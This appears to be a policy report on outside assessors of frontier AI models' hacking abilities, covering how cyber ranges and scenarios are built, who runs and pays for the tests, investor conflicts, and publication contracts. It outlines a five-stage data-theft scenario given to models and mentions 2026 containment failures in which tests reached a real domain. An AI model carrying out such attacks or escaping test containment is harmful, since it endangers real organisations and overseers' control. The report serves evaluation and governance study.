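### Which of these are range tests

A range test in the strict sense needs a sealed-off simulated network. AISI's two early ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, clearly qualify. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Suite | What the model attacks | What a success shows | Main weakness | Range test? |
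|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges | A program, a security tool or a few simulated devices | The model has a particular skill | Doesn't test whether the model can combine skills | Only the network tasks, on a small scale |
| CyScenarioBench | The simulated network of a fictional organisation | The model can carry an attack through several stages | Few scenarios, so one more or less changes the score a lot | Yes, if the network is sealed |
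| FrontierCyber | Current products, hosted by the firm | The model can break into something people use | A failure may mean only that there was no way in | No |

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. This is reasonable, but a simulated network connected to the internet is no longer isolated, so a buyer who asks for a range test should find out whether the network will be connected. Most of FrontierCyber's challenges involve a single product, although Irregular plans to add some that require moving between several machines.

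### How a scenario is made

Irregular's best-known scenario is about a malicious employee. The firm has withdrawn the scenario because the 2026 incidents began in it, and has published an outline of its design.

The designers started with the threat of an employee at a medium-sized company trying to get sensitive data from a production database without authorization. Irregular says that its customers and its own analysts both considered this an important risk. Because the attacker is an employee, the scenario presumably starts with some knowledge of the company or access to it, and would show little about how well a model breaks in from outside.

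To design its scenarios, Irregular studies real incidents and records the decisions the attackers made and the obstacles they met. It turns these into an attack tree and builds a new network around it, with a layout that doesn't appear in any public challenge. A model whose training data included accounts of the original incident should gain little advantage from them.

The network also needs a fictional owner. Irregular's engineers chose a company name and checked that no existing company or website used it. The check missed a little-known real domain, and that oversight contributed to the 2026 incidents. Even a perfect check would go out of date as people register domains, so the firm now wants to repeat it before each run.

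The outline of the malicious-employee scenario has five stages:

1. Survey the company's systems.
2. Find and use private keys, the secret files that give access to some of them.
3. Gather information about the target.
4. Extract the data.
5. Try to avoid detection, which in practice probably applies throughout.

The model's instructions included the target company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated systems, but no directions for getting from one stage to the next.

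Before using a scenario, the designers also rate its difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains the current method, which splits a scenario into steps and scores each on the skills it requires: finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, gathering information, deceiving people and staying hidden. A newcomer to security research could manage a step that scores below 4, while a step that scores 9 or more requires a top specialist.

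Irregular combines scores with a formula in which the highest score counts most, because simple addition would make a long series of easy steps look harder than a single brilliant one. If a step requires two skills with scores *a* and *b*, its difficulty is ln(e^*a* + e^*b* − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. A step that scores 3.0 for exploitation and 1.9 for staying hidden comes out at 3.2, and one that scores 3.0 for both comes out at 3.7. The firm combines the steps of a scenario in the same way, then adds as many as two points for the planning needed to coordinate the whole operation.

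Irregular tried this on a public ten-step exercise that imitates a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, so a newcomer could in theory do any single step, but the whole exercise scored 5.4, or medium difficulty. This fits the firm's view that combining steps is a separate skill, but it isn't independent evidence, because Irregular chose the formula and calls the two-point limit its current best estimate.

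The ratings are judgments by the people who wrote the scenario. Irregular gives them reference tables and requires a colleague to review the scores, which should make the scores fairly consistent. The British government instead asks for human baselines in its contracts with range suppliers. Those cost more, but they can show that the designers were wrong about what people find hard. Neither method directly measures how hard a scenario is for a model.

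### Who else tests, and who runs the tests

Developers' system cards and reports mention a few other outside contributors. An outside contributor may write the tasks, run them, or do both.

| Model | Outside contribution to the cyber tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | All three of Irregular's suites | Irregular |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Apparently Anthropic |
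| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Range tests by AISI | AISI |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Public tests written by academic researchers and others | Anthropic |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Atomic Challenges and CyScenarioBench | Irregular, by its own account |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | A test of deceiving people, by Charlemagne Labs | Apparently Meta |

Anthropic lists Irregular's CyScenarioBench among five capability tests in its account of Claude Opus 5, and mentions AISI's range tests separately as external. This suggests that Anthropic ran CyScenarioBench itself.

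Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, says that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Its cyber capability tests are the same as for Opus 5, except that CyScenarioBench and AISI's ranges are missing. Anthropic had disclosed the incidents in Irregular's tests a month earlier, which may explain why CyScenarioBench was left out. AISI had stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident of its own. It resumed most testing only around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), so it probably couldn't have tested the model on its ranges in time.

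Two of the remaining tests come from outside authors. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. ExploitGym, by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, including some at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, asks a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic ran both. In ExploitGym, automatic checks confirm that an attack succeeded, but Anthropic had each model judge whether its own successful attacks had used the intended flaw, so that part of the grading was not independent.

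Meta's report is less clear about who ran the tests, because it doesn't identify who operated the model. It credits Irregular with developing the Atomic Challenges but presents the results as part of Meta's own assessment, while Irregular writes that it evaluated the model. Irregular reports success rates of 75% or above on single tasks, whereas Meta reports an overall average of 67%. The two companies may have counted different tasks or used separate runs, so the figures don't show who ran the tests.

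Charlemagne Labs supplied Meta with 852 conversations in which a model tries to persuade a sceptical simulated victim to do something unwise, such as clicking a link. Another AI model grades the attempts. Gray Swan, which sold hacking challenges to the British government, also appears in Meta's report, for tests of whether attackers can hijack the model with hidden instructions. These tests measure the model's own security rather than its ability to attack others.

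Whoever runs the tests makes many small decisions that affect the score. Having an outsider write the questions can stop the developer from making them easy, but a developer that runs the tests still chooses the harness, the budget and which failed runs to repeat. When the firm runs the tests, it makes at least some of those decisions, though the developer still controls which version of the model the firm receives and when. The advantage of running tests in-house is that the developer has more time and knows best how to get good work out of its own model.

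Outside experts sometimes review the developer's methods instead of running the tests themselves. Anyone can download and modify OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so the company tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Few other organisations could afford to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its approach and results, and changed the procedure in response. Such a review can catch a badly designed test but is less likely to catch a result that the developer recorded wrongly.

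A firm has the most freedom with a model it can run on its own machines. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular hosted the model itself and tested it on all three suites. It didn't depend on the developer for access, so the developer couldn't set a deadline or switch versions halfway through. A firm can only do this once the model's files are available, which for most open-weight models is on release day.

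## Who pays for an assessment and what each side stands to gain

Irregular could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, but this is unusual. Before most releases, the developer chooses the assessor, decides what access it gets and usually pays it. The developer also has a stake in the result, since a high risk rating can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release.

### What developers pay

OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline because of their philosophy. It pays in money, in credits for using its models, or both. The company says no payment depends on the results.

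This rule bars a bonus for a reassuring report, but it doesn't protect the assessor's next contract. A client could pay the full fee for an unwelcome report and never hire the firm again without breaking the rule.

The size of these fees isn't public. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the terms of the agreement are confidential, so an assessor isn't free to announce what it earned. The British range contracts are a poor guide to these fees because they mainly paid for building tasks, not for assessing a particular model.

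Credits can be worth a lot. The median attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 1,000 attempts would cost very roughly $168,000. Even an assessor that refuses a fee will probably want free usage, and only the developer can provide that for an unreleased model.

### Irregular's revenue and investors

In September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and reached "millions in annual revenue". The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the round. Swish Ventures and two technology chief executives, Assaf Rappaport of Wiz and Ofir Ehrlich of Eon, also invested. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites a source close to the deal who put the firm's value at $450 million.

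If revenue was below $10 million, the investors valued Irregular at more than 45 times its annual sales. That price makes sense only if they expected it to grow far beyond testing models for a handful of developers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* predicts that this growth will come from defences against new models, which ordinary companies will need as they adopt AI. Irregular can develop these defences early because its testing work gives it access to models before their release, so on this plan the access matters more than the developers' fees. Irregular likewise said it would use the investment to build defensive systems.

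A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported a new round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The round was not final on September 23, and Irregular did not answer the newspaper's questions. No report of its closing seems to have appeared by early December, so $1.5 billion is best read as a valuation under negotiation. The firm had 50 employees in September.

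Three of the four firms that led these two rounds have also invested in developers whose models Irregular tests. Anthropic (2026) names Sequoia and Greenoaks among the four lead investors in the $65 billion it raised in May. OpenAI (2026) lists Sequoia and Thrive as participants in its $122 billion round, which closed in March.

| Investor | Irregular | Anthropic, May 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
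| Sequoia Capital | Co-led the 2025 round | Lead investor | Participant |
| Redpoint Ventures | Co-led the 2025 round | Not named | Not named |
| Thrive Capital | Co-leading the 2026 round, not final in September | Not named | Participant |
| Greenoaks | Co-leading the 2026 round, not final in September | Lead investor | Not named |

Redpoint may still own shares in either developer, because each announcement covers only one round. The announcements also don't give the size of each investor's stake. But the developers are so much larger that even a small stake in one could be worth more than a large stake in Irregular. Anthropic's round valued it at $965 billion, so a 1% fall would erase more than six times the value Globes reported for Irregular.

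An investor in both companies would therefore lose money overall if an assessment helped Irregular's reputation but slightly damaged Anthropic's. Sequoia has less reason to favour one developer over another, since it has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it gains if both look safe. There is no public evidence that any investor has tried to influence an assessment, and a fund that owns part of a developer also has reason to want dangerous abilities found before release. Still, a system card that calls Irregular external should mention that it shares investors with the developer.

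### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

Irregular's known clients include four frontier developers, so losing one could cost it a large part of its revenue. Developers can hire other firms for at least some kinds of testing. Alice, a firm that attacks models to find how they fail, works for Anthropic, Google and Cohere and raised $140 million in August 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*.

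A developer that releases a model with an undetected ability to break into networks may face a scandal, so it has good reason to pay for an accurate assessment. Some developers may also welcome a high score as proof of progress. But nearly every client wants a quick assessment with no embarrassing surprises. An assessor can accommodate this without falsifying anything, by skipping a last round of harness improvements or describing an ambiguous run cautiously. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a false score.

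The assessor's plans to sell defences give it the opposite incentive, because companies are more likely to buy protection against AI attackers if they have read that such attackers are dangerous. When Irregular raised its first large sum, a Sequoia partner said the real AI security threats had yet to emerge.

Irregular doesn't seem to overstate the threat in its published conclusions, however. It found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than its predecessor and said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did not materially change the threat landscape. Both conclusions would suit a paying client better than a company selling defences, but they may also be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest range, which is consistent with Irregular's assessment of that model.

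Early access makes an assessor dependent on the developer even when the fee is small. A firm that sees models before release learns what attackers will be able to do and can plan its products accordingly. If the developer ended the relationship, the firm would lose this knowledge as well as the fee. A nonprofit that takes no fee is also dependent, because it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

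Working for several rival developers should discourage an assessor from favoring any of them. If OpenAI learned that a firm had given Anthropic an overly generous report, it would have no reason to trust that firm's report on its own model. But each developer normally sees the details of its own assessment and only a summary of its rivals', so a slightly generous report could easily go unnoticed. The deterrent is stronger when AISI tests the same model, since a large disagreement would embarrass the firm.

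The incidents of 2026 suggest that clients and investors will forgive a lot after a public failure when few firms can do the work. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes in September that the bad publicity had done no damage and that work with the leading developers had grown. He was raising money at the time, so he had a strong reason to say this, and Anthropic's September system card left out Irregular's scenario test. But the firm's reported valuation was more than three times that of 2025, so investors apparently believed him. The incidents were failures of containment, and clients might react differently to a firm caught slanting its results.

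### Selling both the training and the test

Nevo also told Globes that Irregular was strengthening models' defensive abilities and helping to train them to be safer, but he did not say what that help involved. SimSpace, too, supplies both training material and tests.

Training and testing can use almost the same product. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and a range with automatic grading is well suited to this.

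If a firm sells both training networks and tests, a model that has practised on its networks may learn the designers' habits, such as where they tend to leave passwords, and then score higher on the firm's tests than it would on a network built by someone else. Keeping the test tasks out of the training set wouldn't fully prevent this, because the same people would have designed both. If the training is meant to make the model refuse to carry out attacks, the firm would also be assessing whether its own training worked.

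The other problem is that the training contract could easily be worth more than the testing contract, because training can take far more attempts and continues between releases. A firm might then hesitate to risk the training contract over an unwelcome assessment. A buyer should ask what else the assessor sells to the developer and what share of its income each service brings in.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

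An assessor can have a commercial interest in the results even when no developer pays for the assessment. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a ranking called the Cyber Weapon Index in September 2026, apparently without a commission from any developer, and the results support buying what Booz Allen sells.

Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 American and Chinese models and gave each an index score, which is the average of two numbers. The first measures whether the model can find weaknesses in compiled programs without seeing the source code. This test uses a small program with a planted weakness and a large piece of real software with a previously unknown one. The second measures how far the model gets through an attack on a company network, with and without a stolen login. Claude Mythos had the highest index score, 80, with 74 for finding weaknesses and 86 for the attack. Grok-4.5 came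 next with 49.

Booz Allen (2026) announced the index in the same press release as Guile, a product that deceives attacking AI agents about the network they are in. The firm calls this approach "counter AI". The index report's first recommendation is to adopt counter-AI methods aggressively and at once, and the firm reports that they reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its tests. *Vellox Labs Guile*, the product page, also advertises a 95% reduction.

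The report also calls for binding deadlines for critical infrastructure operators, mandatory exercises with independent validation, and a national programme to test AI models. Booz Allen works for the US government on defence, civil and national security projects, so it could bid for much of this work. The recommendations may still be good, but the firm would profit from most of them.

Some findings deserve more trust than others. The model scores are based on the network's logs as well as the transcripts, so a model got no credit for merely claiming success. AISI also found Claude Mythos Preview well ahead of the next best model in April. Booz Allen even reported a result that weakens its sales pitch. Most models found the planted weakness, but only Anthropic's best ones identified the real one, and the company concludes that defenders still have some time.

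The report gives much less support for the 95% figure. It explains in detail how the firm scored the models, but it doesn't state how many attacks the firm ran against the counter-AI defences, on what network, or how often the attackers succeeded without those defences. A fall from 100 successes to 5 and a fall from 20 to 1 are both 95% reductions, but the second is much weaker evidence.

The report's forecast also calls for caution. The report says only one model can complete the whole attack, although its table shows three others reaching the final objective at least occasionally. It then predicts that most models will be able to complete the attack within six months. By October 28 the index covered 30 models, three of which had reached what Booz Allen calls "autonomous frontier capability". The six months are not over, but most of the 30 models were still far from that level.

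Developers apparently weren't paying for Booz Allen's index, but they still had some influence over it. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because Booz Allen lacked specially authorised accounts for them. Booz Allen marks such models in the ranking, but a reader who overlooks the mark could mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

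Nobody has run an experiment on how payment affects AI assessors. The closest good evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors. Some people in the business said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements properly.

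Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement in a two-year trial with the regulator. The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
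- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, whereas factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

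Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and drew little attention. The new rules reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

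Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, they found that the same firms reported more truthfully when the factory didn't choose or pay them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better rules attracting better auditors, which makes the result especially relevant to firms that regard themselves as honest.

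The trial can't show which part of the package had the largest effect, because every factory under the new rules got all of it. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still make up the numbers if nobody checked, and checks alone would be weak if factories could keep hiring the most lenient auditor. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but it doesn't come from the random assignment.

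The credit rating industry, which is richer and more closely watched, shows a similar pattern. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, and that company often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

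This was not an experiment, so other differences between the agencies could explain part of the gap. But a conflict of interest would make the gap grow with the amount of business at stake, and a general difference in method wouldn't obviously do that.

### Where the comparison with AI assessors holds

AI assessments have the same basic arrangement as factory audits in Gujarat. The company being assessed chooses the assessor, usually pays it and receives its report. An AI assessor may be even more dependent on its client than a Gujarat auditor, who could look for work at hundreds of other factories.

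The most common form of cheating in Gujarat would also be hard to detect in AI testing. The limit in Gujarat was a number, so researchers could see that too many readings fell just below it. A developer's threshold for dangerous cyber ability is usually a description, such as whether a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, so no one can plot how many assessments fall just short of it.

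The comparison is weaker in other respects. Regulators in Gujarat could fine or close a factory over a bad reading, so its owner had a strong reason to want a false one. A developer whose model gets a high cyber score can often still release it with more safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer also uses the results to decide which safeguards it needs, so a false result harms it too. The factories had little use for an accurate report, and some of their auditors charged fees too low to cover the work of producing one.

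An auditor in Gujarat also had little to gain from exaggerating pollution, but an AI assessor that sells defences may gain from exaggerating danger. Fixing the assessor's fee would not remove that incentive. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI assessors falsify results, and nothing published shows that they do. It is much better evidence that professional standards and the threat of losing a licence can fail when the client controls the next contract. OpenAI's payment rule makes the current fee independent of the result, while the new rules in Gujarat also made the following year's fee independent of it.

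### Remedies and what they cost

#### Refusing the developers' money

An assessor can refuse to take money from developers. The best-known example is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free model usage, and it promises that when it assesses a company, it will disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

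Someone else has to pay instead. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, a topic page from a conference series, says that METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months before August 2026. That is close to the $80 million Irregular raised in 2025, but METR's donors don't expect a profit. The money is for all of METR's research and for a larger team, so a small group that tested only hacking ability could operate on less money.

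Donors can have interests too. METR's supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which Anthropic lists among its significant investors. METR does not say that the firm itself donated, and the connection is remote, but it illustrates how hard it has become to find wealthy donors with no link to an AI company.

#### Pooled funding

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the assessors, so a developer that disliked a report could not withhold the next fee. METR already receives money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, but these collect donations from philanthropists rather than fees from developers.

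In Gujarat, the pool paid 88% more per audit than factories had been paying, and the repeat measurements cost extra. Much of the increase covered work that auditors had previously skipped. If developers' fees already cover a thorough assessment, a pool might add little cost beyond its administration. But if assessors are spending two or three days on work that needs two or three weeks, thorough assessments would cost much more, no matter who paid for them.

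The pool would also need an independent manager. If the developers ran it together, an assessor might worry about displeasing all of them instead of losing one client.

#### Assignment by a third party

A regulator or another neutral body could choose the assessor, at random or in rotation. This addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because leniency would no longer win a firm more work. But it requires several capable firms to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of certified auditors, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model on realistic networks, and some of them have worked together.

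The main expense would be keeping those firms ready, since each would need private tasks that the others hadn't seen. At the prices the British government paid for custom ranges, one set for each of three firms would cost roughly £1.5 million to £3 million in total, and the firms might have to replace those sets every year or so. Salaries and model usage would be extra. Developers would also lose time while a newly assigned firm learned how to get good work out of the model, and they would have to trust more outsiders with unreleased models.

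#### Public institutes

Taxpayers pay for assessments by a public institute such as AISI, which has no fee to lose and doesn't sell defences. The British government's three contracts for hacking tasks came to just over £2 million, and AISI also needs staff, servers and a secure place to run the tests. Public money can also support independent groups such as METR, which AISI helps fund.

Public funding doesn't make an institute fully independent. AISI still relies on developers to volunteer their models early enough to test. A government may also want its AI industry to prosper, or want to stay on good terms with companies whose models it uses. These pressures still matter, though they are probably weaker than a commercial tester's fear of losing its main client.

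#### What a developer can do alone

A developer could, without waiting for a common fund or a regulator, sign a contract with an assessor for its next five releases. The contract would set a fixed fee for each release and bar the developer from cancelling because of the results. The assessor would then have much less to lose from an unwelcome report, at least until the contract neared its end. The developer would lose some flexibility and be stuck with a firm whose methods might fall behind.

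An AI developer could also refuse to buy other services from its assessor. US law already limits what else accountants can sell to the companies they audit. Such a rule would deprive the developer of useful help, since the people who know best how a model attacks networks are often best placed to train it not to.

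## What is kept secret and who approves publication

Even an assessor guaranteed its next five assessments might not be free to publish its findings. The contract terms that OpenAI has made public require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval first. Assessors also keep some things secret themselves, mainly their tasks. There are good reasons for much of this secrecy, but they apply to different details and stop applying at different times.

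### Three kinds of secrecy

Developers protect unreleased models because competitors want to know when the next model is coming and how good it is, and attackers want access to a version without safeguards. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality that METR, an assessor, uses. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Most of this secrecy is unnecessary once the model is released.

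Assessors keep their tasks secret, partly so that models can't train on them. Irregular never releases its CyScenarioBench scenarios for this reason. Secrecy also protects the tasks' commercial value, because a competitor that got hold of Irregular's scenarios could copy them without doing the research behind them. Other firms market tasks to AI developers. Turing's *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need* advertises 50 security tasks for both training and testing, with 30 new ones a week. A task needs protection for as long as the assessor uses it, so this secrecy has no fixed end date.

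AI developers and the firms that test their models both withhold details of unpatched flaws and working attacks, because attackers could use them. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's own tests, OpenAI withheld the products' names and how the attacks worked. This reason for secrecy disappears once most users have installed a fix. But publishing the details then makes a challenge built on the flaw less useful to the assessor, because it can no longer test whether a model could discover the flaw, only whether it can exploit a known one.

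The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. According to AISI's summary, it still allows evaluators to withhold cyber datasets to prevent misuse and contamination.

### What contamination does to a score

A task is contaminated if the model saw the task or its solution in training, or can look up the answer during the test. OpenAI found a clear case in ExploitBench, the public test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. In one task, the model received the description and patch of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then took control of the program using a different flaw, from 2024, that it recalled, so its success relied partly on memory.

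OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on this version, according to an analysis of OpenAI's figures by the Italian firm noze (*GPT-6 Astra*). Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Still, this result is the best evidence that assessors have a real reason to keep tasks private.

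However, fewer people can find mistakes in a private test. OpenAI discovered that the automatic grader in SEC-bench Pro, another public test, could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI improved the grader and reported the change to the test's maintainer. If one of Irregular's graders had a similar fault, only Irregular and perhaps its clients could notice.

Private tasks can leak too. To run a task, an assessor usually has to send it to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep a copy.

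### The contract excerpts OpenAI has published

In November 2025, OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The assessor is a "Supplier" in some excerpts and a "Researcher" in another, so they probably come from more than one agreement. It isn't public which of these terms, if any, Irregular signed. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testing, but its list of topics did not include publication rights.

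The agreement defines confidential information as anything the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products, customers or technology, the terms of the agreement itself, and the supplier's own work product. The first two are ordinary in commercial contracts. The third would normally include the supplier's results and report, so an assessor's findings are confidential as soon as it writes them down. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the supplier already had, or that it received legitimately from someone else. The supplier's existing tasks would presumably fall under the second exception.

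The supplier may use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI. Read literally, this would stop Irregular from using what it learns about an unreleased model to design the defences it hopes to sell, although early access is part of the company's appeal to investors. Irregular may have negotiated better terms, or it may wait until each model is public before using what it learned.

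A separate clause on research publications gives the supplier some freedom back. It may use its work for research, academic publication, science or education if it meets all of these conditions:

- The use is not commercial.
- The use reveals no confidential information, unless OpenAI has permitted this in writing beforehand.
- OpenAI has reviewed the publication and approved it in writing.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The clause doesn't limit the review to these grounds, so its wording would let OpenAI refuse approval because it disliked a conclusion.

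The ban on commercial use is awkward for a company like Irregular, whose posts about its assessments both inform the public and advertise the firm. OpenAI evidently tolerates this, since it lists Irregular's GPT-5 post among the publications it has reviewed. But Irregular would be relying on OpenAI's goodwill for some of its marketing.

Under these terms, an assessor that waits for a model's release before publishing has less to keep secret but still needs approval. The publications clause defines a model as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the proposed publication date, and this applies to every version and snapshot. The "Researcher" excerpt is less restrictive. It allows noncommercial publication of results from the publicly available version without approval, and its confidentiality rules expire after two years, except for trade secrets.

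For firms that test models' hacking ability, this is less useful than it seems. They usually test an early checkpoint or a version with its safeguards off, and neither may ever be released to the public. They could repeat the test on the released product, but its filters would probably block many of the runs. Publishing the most informative results will therefore probably require OpenAI's approval even after release.

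In plain words, an assessor bound by the stricter excerpts could not do any of the following without OpenAI's permission:

- warn the public that an unreleased model can break into company networks
- publish a transcript from a version that never came out
- use unpublished results to correct a misleading paragraph in the system card
- disclose its fee or its publication terms
- probably, reveal that OpenAI had refused to approve a report

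The "Researcher" excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, though the assessor must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts has an exception for voluntarily warning a government. The full contracts may contain one. If they don't, an assessor who wanted to warn a government would have to persuade OpenAI to act or to give permission.

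### What is known about Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published comparable contract terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three and OpenAI, has outlined its members' general approach to outside assessments, but this outline is much less informative than a contract.

METR's report on GPT-5 offers some indirect evidence about who approves publication. METR wrote in it that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and that no other report then on METR's website had needed such approval.

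METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. This tells readers whether the missing text matters, but not what the companies could have demanded. METR takes no money from AI companies, so a commercial firm like Irregular may work under quite different terms.

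### What the public learned about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI included a short section on Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra in its system card, and Irregular published its own post about it. The main counts agree, but this confirms little because both texts report the same tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios and 20 of 22 Atomic Challenges.

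OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published about three months before GPT-6 Astra's release, recommends that assessment reports disclose certain details where security and confidentiality allow, including the harness, safeguards, budget, number of attempts and checks for problems such as contamination. The two texts on GPT-6 Astra leave out most of these details.

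| Detail | OpenAI's section on Irregular | Irregular's post |
|---|---|---|
| Success by difficulty on FrontierCyber | None of the seven hardest challenges, no rates for the rest | 63% of easy, 30% of medium and 39% of hard challenges, none of the hardest |
| Internet access | None, according to Irregular | Not stated |
| Defences switched off in the target | Not stated | The browser's content sandbox |
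| Cost per success | About a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's | "Substantially" lower, without a figure |
| Harness and reasoning setting | Not stated | Not stated |
| Model's safeguards on or off | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts per task, time and token limits | Not stated | Not stated |
| Checks for contamination, refusals or cheating | Not stated | Not stated |

Some of the differences between OpenAI's system card and Irregular's account matter. The system card mentions successful attacks on browsers, and someone who read it alone might conclude that the model could take over a computer through a web page. Irregular explains that it had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Only OpenAI reports Irregular's assurance that the tests had no public internet access. This was important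 to know after the summer's incidents, especially because Irregular had declined to say whether there were more.

Neither text includes transcripts, a task list or an account of what changed during OpenAI's review. Secrecy explains why the tasks are missing, but the number of attempts per task seems unlikely to help a competitor or an attacker. Irregular could probably have added that number and the token limits in a sentence or two.

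Secrecy about flaws can also make apparent contradictions impossible to resolve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that one of the flaws Irregular's tests uncovered lets a read-only database user change and delete data. Irregular describes a database flaw that lets such a user run commands on the server, which is considerably worse. These may be two different flaws, or OpenAI may have described only part of the damage. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither company names the database.

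Irregular publishes more detail about its results than it used to. Its *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* contained no scores. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* said that the model had solved every atomic challenge but gave no success rates. The posts on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra include both counts and success rates.

### Whether approval rights go too far

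A developer with a right of approval could mislead the public without editing any report. Suppose five assessors examine a model, and the developer approves four reassuring reports but withholds an alarming one. The four published reports may all be accurate, but readers would wrongly think the assessors agreed. Readers might not know a report was missing, because the fifth assessor might not be free to mention its work.

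Developers can reply that review is necessary to catch leaks. METR (2026) largely agrees, and in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol calls it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for sensitive information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for confidentiality and not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

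OpenAI has also published findings more alarming than its assessor's, which a company using its approval rights to hide danger would be unlikely to do. The assessor, Irregular, saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI reported that in its own tests the model developed a working attack on the official release of a hardened browser. OpenAI rated the model "Critical".

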